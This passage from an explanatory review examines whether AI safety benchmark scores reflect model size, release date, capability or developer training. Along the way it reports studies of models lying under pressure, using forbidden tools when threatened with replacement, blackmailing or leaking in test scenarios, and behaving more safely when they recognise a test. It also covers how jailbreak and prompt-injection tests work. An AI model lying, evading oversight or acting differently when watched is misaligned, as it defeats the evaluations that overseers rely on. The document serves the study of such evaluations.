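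A mixed-effects model can partly guard against this by giving more weight to comparisons within families, but only if the estimated variance between families is above zero. When the estimate is zero, the calculation becomes an ordinary regression that pools all 45 AI models. Any real difference between Llama and the newer families can then be counted as an effect of date, which may be why the family effect looks like zero. Giving each family its own fixed starting level would avoid the problem, since the size and date effects would come only from comparisons within families. Nakao and Takemoto do not report that version.

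The regression also does not apply to the widest gap in the study, the 67 points between Llama and Claude. For the equation to give Claude's average of 13.5%, a model would have to be about 2.4 standard deviations above average in both size and release date, which is probably outside the range of the 45 models. Release date alone does not explain the gap either. When Nakao and Takemoto plotted violations against release date, closed models had lower rates throughout than open-weight models of the same age.

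The paper's "strong determinant" finding covers all the families, including closed ones, before adjustment, while the zero estimate covers four open-weight families after adjustment. The two can both be true, which partly resolves the apparent contradiction between them. But the paper also notes that Llama models had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters, and takes this as a sign that a family's training matters more than size. Another explanation, based on the regression, is that those models are large but old. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

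The test relied heavily on OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the harmful instructions, GPT-5 checked them and GPT-5.4 judged the responses. GPT-4.1 refused five times to write instructions for three of the nine categories (physical abuse, misdiagnosis and tampering with medical devices), so the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote those. Device tampering had one of the highest violation rates in most families. Nakao and Takemoto suggest this is because such instructions resemble legitimate clinical commands, but the switch to GPT-4.1 mini could also have contributed. The two researchers checked 45 of the 19,440 responses by hand and found the judge's scores reasonable.

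A judge that favoured its own family would distort the GPT average in the first table but have little effect on the size and date effects, because none of the 45 models in the regression is a GPT model. A judge that was more lenient towards the style of newer models would be a bigger problem, and 45 responses are too few to rule that out.

### Studies that find little effect of size

*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reported no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Resistance varied far more by developer, with every Anthropic model resisting over 75% of the attacks and every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisting fewer than half. Giskard, which sells security testing for AI systems, runs the benchmark with funding from Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public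 bank Bpifrance.

Giskard has a commercial interest in telling buyers that they cannot assume a model is safe, but the result also has a plausible technical explanation. Some jailbreaks hide a request in a code or an elaborate role-play. A small model may fail to understand the request and so do nothing harmful, which the test counts as resistance. Berenstein found that less capable models did better against encoded attacks and thinks this resistance is probably an artefact. If larger models are better at both refusing and understanding attacks, the two effects can cancel out. On Phare's separate test of harmful content, larger models did score better.

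Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, which covers more than 50 models, describes larger models as "generally safer" except against encoded jailbreaks. The company's conclusion about size therefore depends on which parts of the benchmark it is summarising. The analysis also describes recent models as generally safer, but reports no progress on misinformation, factual accuracy or encoded jailbreaks. Its chart of scores against release date has a trend line with an R² of 0.00, so release date explains almost none of the spread in those scores.

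Jindal and colleagues also saw no apparent trend with size in their test of seven models. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and only a very large effect would show up among the other six models.

Their results also rank Llama at the opposite end from the hospital-robot study. The Llama 2 models behaved harmfully in 2.4% to 3.7% of conversations, depending on length, compared with 8.2% to 9.5% for the Mistral models. The Llama 2 models also refused to engage in about half of all conversations, compared with 14% to 20% for GPT-4o. The two studies tested different generations of Llama on different tasks. A chatbot can refuse in ordinary prose, but the robot's controller had to answer in a rigid command format, and Nakao and Takemoto cite evidence that models refuse less reliably under such constraints.

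*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports that a small Llama model scored higher for caution than a large one. Each model answered 300 questions written as if from parents, and a program scored the answers from 0 to 15. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.36 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 9.70, a result Zolfaghari calls a "scale paradox".

The paradox disappears if failed requests are excluded. Twenty-four requests to the 70B model failed because the hosting service limited traffic, and Zolfaghari gave each failure a score of zero. The other 276 answers must have averaged about 10.54 (9.70 × 300/276), slightly more than the small model's score. The 70B model's rate of referring parents to a doctor also rises, from 91.3% to about 99%. Zolfaghari states that excluding the failures did not change the conclusions, which is hard to reconcile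 with these averages. The scores also call for caution because the scoring program looked for set phrases and found no recognition of an emergency in any of the 900 responses, even though the models had instructions to tell parents to call 911 when necessary.

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models and concluded that families behave consistently across generations and sizes, which they attribute more to later training than to scale. The statistical support is thin, because their test for a difference between Llama and Qwen did not reach significance (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for unsafe answers). These p-values are consistent with a comparison of only three models per family.

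Some of the Llama figures look unstable. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, over-refusal rose from 6.6% for Llama 2 to 17.1% for Llama 3, then fell to 8.6% for Llama 3.1. On OR-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B had a higher unsafe rate than the smaller, older Llama 3 8B (4.4% compared with 0.3%), though its over-refusal rate was lower (0.3% compared with 11.1%).

The choice of judge adds further doubt. Llama 3.3 70B was the main judge in the study, so it scored its own answers. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, ranked the models' unsafe rates quite differently, and the correlation between the two judges was only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B on ToxiGen, one judge gave an unsafe rate of 0.11% and the other 1.12%. Rates this low also leave little room for size to make a difference. Qwen 2.5's unsafe rate on OR-Bench was 0.16% at 7 billion parameters and zero at 32 billion and 72 billion.

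### A strong size effect, mixed up with how the models ran

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) found a much larger effect of size. Pal gave each of 12 models 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. On the wrapped requests, the unsafe rate averaged 61% for five small models and 18% for six large ones. A sixth small model, Phi-3.5-mini, had an unsafe rate of only 25%.

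Small models often gave confused replies that were neither clear refusals nor clear help, and the judge model may have counted some of these as harmful. As a stress test, Pal subtracted each model's whole share of confused replies from its unsafe rate. The average unsafe rate fell to about 40% for the five small models and 16% for the large ones. The gap shrank from 44 points to 24, so confused replies could account for nearly half of it.

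| Model | How it ran | Unsafe rate | After subtracting confused replies | Judge's agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Locally, compressed | 70.8% | 39.7% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Locally, compressed | 51.2% | 38.9% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Hosted service | 12.6% | 11.2% | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Locally, compressed | 53.8% | 36.4% | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Hosted service | 17.4% | 15.3% | 0.88 |
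| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | Locally, compressed | 25.4% | 16.2% | 0.85 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | Hosted service | 41.0% | 35.2% | 0.84 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Across the 12 models, agreement fell as the unsafe rate rose, with a correlation of −0.96. The judge was therefore least reliable on the models that looked least safe, and kappa does not measure whether it was too harsh or too lenient on them.

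The Qwen rows come from a single generation, so we can use them to compare sizes with release date nearly fixed. After the subtraction, the models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters have almost the same rate, despite a 14-fold difference in size. The whole drop comes between 7 billion and 72 billion, where the testing conditions also change. Pal ran the small models on a free cloud computer, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and reached the large ones through hosted services. Compression can weaken refusals, and hosted services may add filters. The randomness settings for the models' answers also differed.

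Pal notes that running the same model locally and through a hosted service would show whether hosting matters, but did not plan such a comparison. A test of whether a user's location affects the results provides a rough one. Pal sent jailbreaks to four models through connections in up to five cities, and used a hosted service for Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Their average unsafe rates were about 48% and 30%, similar to the 51% and 25% they had when run locally. The mix of prompts differed, but hosting did not make either small model safe, and Mixtral also had a high unsafe rate despite being hosted. Size, or something that comes with it, probably explains most of the remaining gap.

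Larger models may also have had better or more recent safety training. Phi-3.5-mini has about a twentieth of the parameters of Llama-3.1-70B but matched it after the subtraction, while Mixtral, the oldest model in the study, did far worse than other large models.

Pal also reviews earlier studies, which disagree with one another. The paper that introduced HarmBench, a widely used set of attacks, found no link between size and robustness within families, in tests of models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In a study of models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger ones, an automated attack's success rate rose with size, from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. In another study, a 1.6-billion-parameter model was about four times as easy to attack with direct requests as a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family.

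The range of sizes explains some of this disagreement. A study that starts at 7 billion parameters leaves out the very small models, which have many of the highest unsafe rates. The difficulty of the test also matters. In Pal's data, the smallest and largest Qwen models differ by 10 points on plain requests (11.8% and 1.8%) and by 58 points on wrapped ones. Wrapping multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 6 to 18 for every model, but the same multiplication adds far more points to a rate of 12% than to one of 2%. Two studies of the same models could therefore report a small size effect and a large one only because one used harder attacks.

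### What a release date stands for

Release date is a proxy for whatever changed between one year's models and the next. Nakao and Takemoto interpret their date effect as a sign of better safety training because it remains after they account for size. Better safety training probably explains part of the effect, but newer models have also had more chance to learn from published tests, and many are better at detecting when they are being tested.

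Developers can train on public safety prompts deliberately, or by accident when they train on text from the internet. Jindal and colleagues give this as one reason for generating fresh conversations in each evaluation. Exposure to the exact prompts is unlikely to explain the date effect in the hospital-robot study, since the instructions were new. But newer models may have had practice with similar requests, because Nakao and Takemoto adapted their categories from scenarios in an earlier jailbreak study, which drew on OpenAI's usage policies.

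Test recognition, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, is harder to rule out. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family had that family's highest score.

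That pattern is consistent with recognition growing with release date, but here too date is confounded with size. Anthropic's scores rise from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, but Haiku is the company's small model and Opus is its large one. OpenAI's scores rise less, from 0.78 to 0.83. Li and colleagues also found that all the models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude to be real use. The source of the transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in verdicts and could change the models' ranking.

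Studies of open-weight models differ on whether larger models are better at recognizing that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recognition grows steadily with size across 15 models, but it excludes Qwen because of anomalous patterns. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of recognition in the models' internal activity and finds no smooth trend. In Gemma 2 the signal weakens with size, from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion, and in Qwen 2.5 it goes up and down.

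*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 open-weight models could tell test questions from real requests, and found that training matters more than size. Teaching a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07. The best model reached 0.71, below the 0.82 that people scored in an earlier study. Some models relied on format alone, and several of the better ones dropped to about chance when real requests were written in the style of a benchmark and test questions in a casual style.

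In one study, extra reasoning before the answer made no reliable difference to how often Qwen3 models recognised tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that the reasoning versions of three much larger models recognised tests more often than the non-reasoning versions, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Both results could be correct, because the models in the two studies differ so much in size.

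Recognition of tests also doesn't always grow from one release to the next. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 remarked on being tested less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both could tell tests from real use when asked. For this work, the institute built a simulated workplace that the models could not reliably distinguish from a real one, which is one way to keep recognition from affecting the results.

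### Whether recognising a test makes models look safer

Recognising a test distorts a safety comparison only if it changes a model's answers, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several recent findings. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mention being tested often behave more safely. However, Knecht and colleagues added such remarks to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and saw at most small effects on the answers. The correlation may therefore have a common cause, such as recent training that makes models both safer and more likely to notice tests. Deckenbach and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn about evaluations in training and then act more safely in them without ever mentioning it, which a count of such remarks would miss.

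Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings and measured how often the models complied.

| Framing | Mean compliance |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |

Telling models about a grader made them safer by 4.8 points on average, which fits the idea that they behave better under observation. But telling them that the situation was real made them even safer. Perhaps any added sentence that stresses the stakes makes a model more careful, in which case the first result is little evidence that models respond to tests in particular. The effects also varied widely, with compliance in one model falling by as much as 44 points.

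If recognizing tests lowers models' unsafe rates, it confounds comparisons of developers. The developer with the newer models in the roster will look safer partly because those models notice tests more often, and that advantage will not carry over to real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

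For the open-weight models in the hospital-robot study, test recognition is unlikely to explain most of the date effect, which is 13 points per standard deviation of release date. In another study, telling open-weight models that a grader was watching changed their answers by about 5 points on average, and a model that only suspects a test would probably change less. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is approximate. The argument is weaker for the newest closed models, which recognise tests more reliably and whose sizes are unknown. Whether an analyst should adjust for release date depends on how much of the effect reflects better training and how much reflects familiarity with tests.

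## Are higher safety scores a by-product of capability?

Larger and newer models are usually more capable, so an apparent effect of size or release date on safety scores may be an effect of general capability. A more capable model may do better on a safety test because it knows more or understands the questions better, even if its developer made no extra effort on safety. Ranking models by safety score would then put them in much the same order as ranking them by capability.

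### Correlating safety tests with a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran the first broad check for this problem. Their title is a name for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, from school mathematics to medical exam questions, and rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most between models. That sum is the capability score:

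capability score = w₁ × (result on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (result on test 12)

The capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in the models' results. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

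| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little social stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

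The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlated more closely with the capability score than capability tests typically do with one another. About half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Sycophancy and hazardous knowledge got worse as capability rose. The jailbreak result is less certain, because with 26 models a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the correlation of −0.63 to +0.08.

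Whether a test tracks capability can depend on the scoring formula. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across the chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. Among base models, which have not yet had chat training, the correlation between calibration error and accuracy was 0.03.

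The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and this term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both have zero calibration error. But the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better Brier score.

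Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability and look for safety properties that do not simply rise with it. They also ask developers not to claim safety progress based on benchmarks whose scores simply rise with capability.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions gives its users fewer false answers, whatever the cause, so TruthfulQA can support a claim about a product. It is poor evidence about a developer's safety training, because a larger model with the same training would probably score higher too. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark measures safety well either.

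### Comparing models of equal capability

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked what can be learned from safety scores once capability is held fixed. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools.

R-Judge tests whether a model can tell which records of other agents' actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks with several steps. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so most of the analysis uses the other three benchmarks. To measure capability, Wang and colleagues averaged each model's standardised results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science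 questions.

The analysis used partial rank correlation to hold capability fixed. This method ranks the models on capability, a safety score and another outcome. It fits a straight line that predicts each model's safety rank from its capability rank, and keeps the difference between the actual and predicted ranks. It does the same for the outcome, then calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. A positive result means that models safer than their capability predicts also tend to do better on the outcome than their capability predicts.

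Here is the calculation for five invented models, where rank 5 is the best.

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Task-success rank | Safety difference | Task-success difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | +1.0 |
| F | 4 | 5 | 3 | +1.2 | −0.9 |
| G | 5 | 4 | 5 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

Safety and task success both follow capability closely (rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.9). This makes the safer models look better at their tasks, and the ordinary rank correlation between safety and task success is +0.6. The rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.6, so among models of similar capability, the safer ones do worse.

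Wang and colleagues applied this method to three outcomes from other tests: success on 40 simulated retail tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios that give a model a reason to commit them, and resistance to jailbreaks. The first row of this table gives ordinary rank correlations, and the other rows give correlations with capability held fixed.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
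|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models were better at the retail tasks, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks and were somewhat more likely to blackmail or leak. If safety were a by-product of capability, every value in the first row would be clearly positive.

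The only clear correlation in the other rows is the 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. Its 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and some agreement is expected because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The other eight correlations could easily be due to chance, but with 18 models the study would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they could also be real.

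The adjustment is also limited by how well the benchmarks measure capability. MMLU and GPQA test static knowledge, and Wang and colleagues note that these benchmarks omit planning and tool use. Two models with the same benchmark scores may differ considerably in their skill as agents, and that difference can still affect their safety scores.

AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89 out of 1, although it was one of the weakest on GPQA. It recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless and resisted only 32% of InjecAgent's attacks when its output was valid. Some of its high AgentHarm score may therefore come from incompetence rather than refusal, as with weak models' resistance to encoded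 jailbreaks.

### A high score for always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of records a model flags that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of R-Judge's 571 records, 301 (52.7%) are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this score is higher than those of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, the most of any model, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

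But the program scores 0 on specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless. Its balanced accuracy, the average of specificity and recall, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

How strongly R-Judge scores correlate with capability also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, MMLU had a correlation of 0.76 with F1 and 0.71 with balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 with specificity, even though all three metrics were calculated from the same answers. This is likely because a model can raise its specificity just by labelling more records "safe", or its recall by labelling more "unsafe", and such tendencies may have little to do with ability. Balanced accuracy largely cancels them out, so it mainly measures how well a model distinguishes safe records from unsafe ones, which more capable models do better.

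### Correlations that changed as the roster grew

Wang and colleagues added models in stages, and several correlations changed a great deal along the way.

| Correlation between | Smaller roster | Larger roster |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU and R-Judge specificity | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.45 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
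| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The correlation of −0.64 across seven models appeared to show a trade-off, in which models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour were also more willing to carry out harmful tasks. This pattern disappeared with 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative. The 18-model correlation is also unstable, since leaving out a single developer gives values from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

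The change in the third row is harder to interpret. Among the 19 newly added models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.07, so the pattern in the first 21 did not recur. A different mix of developers does not explain the shift, because subsets of the larger roster with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17. Newer models may behave differently, but the data do not establish that, because the 95% interval for the change between the two rosters runs from −0.25 to +0.78 and so includes zero.

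These results are also weaker evidence than they would be if the study had followed a fixed plan. Wang and colleagues planned each stage after seeing the results of the last, and nobody else can confirm when they wrote their plans. They therefore describe all their analyses as exploratory. Each model ran only once on each test, and the two halves of the blackmail and leaking test agreed only moderately. They did publish every stage, including the ones that weakened their earlier findings.

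The correlation of −0.64 between safety and capability would have seemed a plausible main finding if the comparison had stopped at seven models. The choice of models can create or hide such a correlation, so it depends on the models tested as much as on the benchmark.

### Differences between developers that remain

In Wang and colleagues' data, the safety gaps between developers persist among equally capable models, so capability alone does not explain them. Three models had nearly the same capability score, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

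The researchers removed the part of each model's safety rank that capability predicts, then compared what was left across the seven developers with at least three models. The effect size, ε² (epsilon squared), is about 0 if developers do not differ and 1 if all the remaining variation is between developers. It was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. No single developer was responsible for these results, since leaving out one developer at a time gave values of 0.27 to 0.39 for blackmail and leaks and 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks.

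This seems to conflict with the hospital-robot study, where Nakao and Takemoto found almost no variation between open-weight families after adjusting for size and release date. But their regression left out closed models, while Wang and colleagues included models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which resisted nearly all the jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues also adjusted only for capability, so some of the remaining difference between developers may reflect release date. Some may also reflect filters, because the researchers accessed every model through an online service. They do not claim that developers cause the differences. Capability may also be a mediator, in which case adjusting for it removes part of the developer's effect on safety.

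Within developers, more capable models were sometimes safer and sometimes less safe.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

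The individual correlations are very uncertain. Four models will fall into exactly reversed order by chance once in 24 times, so even Mistral's −1.00 is weak evidence. The Qwen row is more informative about whether safety scores are a by-product of capability. Across the same five models, capability has a strong negative correlation with one safety test and a strong positive correlation with the other, and no single effect of capability on "safety" could produce both.

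*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) instead compares each model with itself across languages. It tested ten leading models in ten languages, giving 100 model-language pairs. Across these pairs, higher MMLU scores went with lower attack success rates (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average. A model that did unusually well on MMLU in some language was therefore no harder to attack in that language.

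The comparison between languages is weaker evidence against an effect of capability than it may seem. Average MMLU scores differed little between some of the languages (89.2% in English, 87.7% in Spanish and 86.2% in German), so capability may have varied too little to have much effect. Attack success rates varied more, at 34.5% in English, 48.3% in Spanish and 43.9% in German. The prompts also concerned different countries, which may have made some sets harder than others.

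### Knowing what is safe and doing it

Some safety tests require very little ability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) put models in simulated workplaces and gave them a task that either of two tools could supposedly complete. One tool was safe but always returned an error. The other worked, but the instructions forbade its use and explained the harm it would do. Up to 12 messages then put increasing pressure on the model, for example by bringing a deadline closer or threatening to replace it. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool at any point.

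Scores for the 12 models ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with the models' ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was about 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues describe this in one place as a correlation with safety and in another as a correlation with the use of forbidden tools, which would give it the opposite meaning. The correlation is weak in either case, but 12 models are too few to rule out a relationship. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.50 to +0.64.

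The design gives a reason to expect only a weak link between capability and safety scores. When asked directly, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, so more knowledge could not have raised their scores much. The tools were also easy to use, so a weak model could not appear safe just because it failed to carry out the harmful action.

Scores on other tests depend much more on understanding. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 requests for help, written as if from people with few real options, such as refugees without papers. The requests only hint at these limits. A judge model scored 15 models on how well they understood each person's situation and how safe their advice was to follow.

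Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not follow capability. They use "capability" to mean how feasible the advice is for the person asking. Claude Opus 4.8 gave much more feasible advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its advice was slightly less safe (2.86 against 2.95 out of 5). Across all 15 models, however, the published scores for understanding and safety correlate at about 0.96. The four models that understood the requests least also gave the least safe advice, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest on both. Part of this correlation may arise because one judge gave both scores, but some correlation is to be expected, since advice that ignores the danger a person is in is unlikely to be safe.

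### Honesty under pressure

Honesty is a useful test case because people often confuse it with accuracy, which clearly rises with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. A model first answers neutrally worded questions about a fact several times, to establish what it consistently answers. It then receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something else, such as an instruction to write a misleading press statement. A lie is an answer under pressure that contradicts the neutral one, and the honesty score is the share of cases without a lie.

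Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. Training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

Some of that second correlation could come from the scoring. If a model gives no consistent answer to the neutral questions, MASK does not count it as lying, so knowing less raises the honesty score. Suppose two models each lie about half the facts they know. One knows 60 facts out of 100 and tells 30 lies, so it scores 70% for honesty. The other knows 90 and tells 45 lies, so it scores 55%, although it is no more inclined to lie.

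This effect is probably small among leading models. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, evasive answers and missing beliefs together make up about 25% to 35% of each model's responses. If all the models lied equally often in the remaining 65% to 75% of responses, their overall lying rates would differ by at most about 15% in relative terms. The actual honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%, so the lying rates range from about 4% to 58%.

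The leaderboard also includes models that were released within a few months of one another but scored very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental scored 55.9% and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 44.5%. Settings also mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% without extended reasoning and 82.1% with it.

Reports from 2026 add to the evidence that honesty depends heavily on the model family. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), most models scored around 45% on MASK, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a study that used the same method and found that honesty varied even among models of similar size and accuracy. A preview of the project *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of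 seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern, in which honesty falls as computing power rises, but two of the most accurate were far more honest than the pattern predicts. A capable model can therefore be trained to be honest, but honesty does not follow automatically from capability.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) found a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to pressure. It compared models' estimates about hospital departments under neutral prompts and under prompts that pushed for a negative verdict. The models with the most accurate neutral estimates changed them most under pressure. The newer models were both more accurate and easier to sway, so the result could reflect either rising capability or something else about recent training.

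### Separating capability from release date

That ambiguity is common, because capability and release date rise together. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) measured the overlap using Artificial Analysis' leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks, which test capability rather than safety. Some configurations are the same model at different reasoning settings.

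Zhu used factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain why benchmark results rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Release date accounted for about half of the variation between models on this factor (R² = 0.505).

Zhu then removed the part of every benchmark result that release date predicts, and repeated the analysis. The main factor's share fell 14.9 points to 59.6%. Models of the same age therefore still seem to differ in general capability. The size of the drop is uncertain, with an interval from −5.3 to +32.7 points. When each model counted only once, the drop was 24.1 points.

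Adjusting a safety comparison for capability therefore also removes part of any effect of release date, and adjusting for date removes part of any effect of capability. A regression can include both, but their correlation makes each estimate less precise. With an R² of 0.505, the variance of each estimate is about twice what it would be if the two were unrelated (1/(1 − 0.505) ≈ 2), so a study would need roughly twice as many models to reach the same precision.

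## Which models are tested, and under what conditions?

Adjusting for size, release date or capability corrects only for differences among the models that testers included. The choice of models and the way testers access each one can also create or hide a gap between two groups.

### How a roster distorts a comparison

A roster made up of leading models makes capability look less important than it is. This is range restriction: a factor that hardly varies among the tested models cannot explain much of the variation in their scores. Suppose capability and safety have a correlation of r among all models, and the spread of capability in the roster is u times the spread among all models. If safety rises in a straight line with capability and the scatter around the line is even, the correlation in the roster is

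r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation across all models is 0.6 and capability is normally distributed, testing only the most capable half (u ≈ 0.60) lowers the observed correlation to 0.41, and testing only the top tenth (u ≈ 0.41) lowers it to 0.29. Capability still matters as much, but the sample leaves out the weaker models needed to show it.

Collider bias can be large. In a hypothetical group of 40 models, half are highly capable and half are safe, with no link between the two. Testers skip the ten models that are neither, because nobody asks about them. Among the 30 models they do test, all ten of the less capable ones are safe but only half of the 20 highly capable ones are, so capable models appear less likely to be safe.

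| | Safe | Unsafe | Models tested | Safe share of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable | 10 | 10 | All 20 | 50% |
| Less capable | 10 | 10 | The 10 safe ones | 100% |

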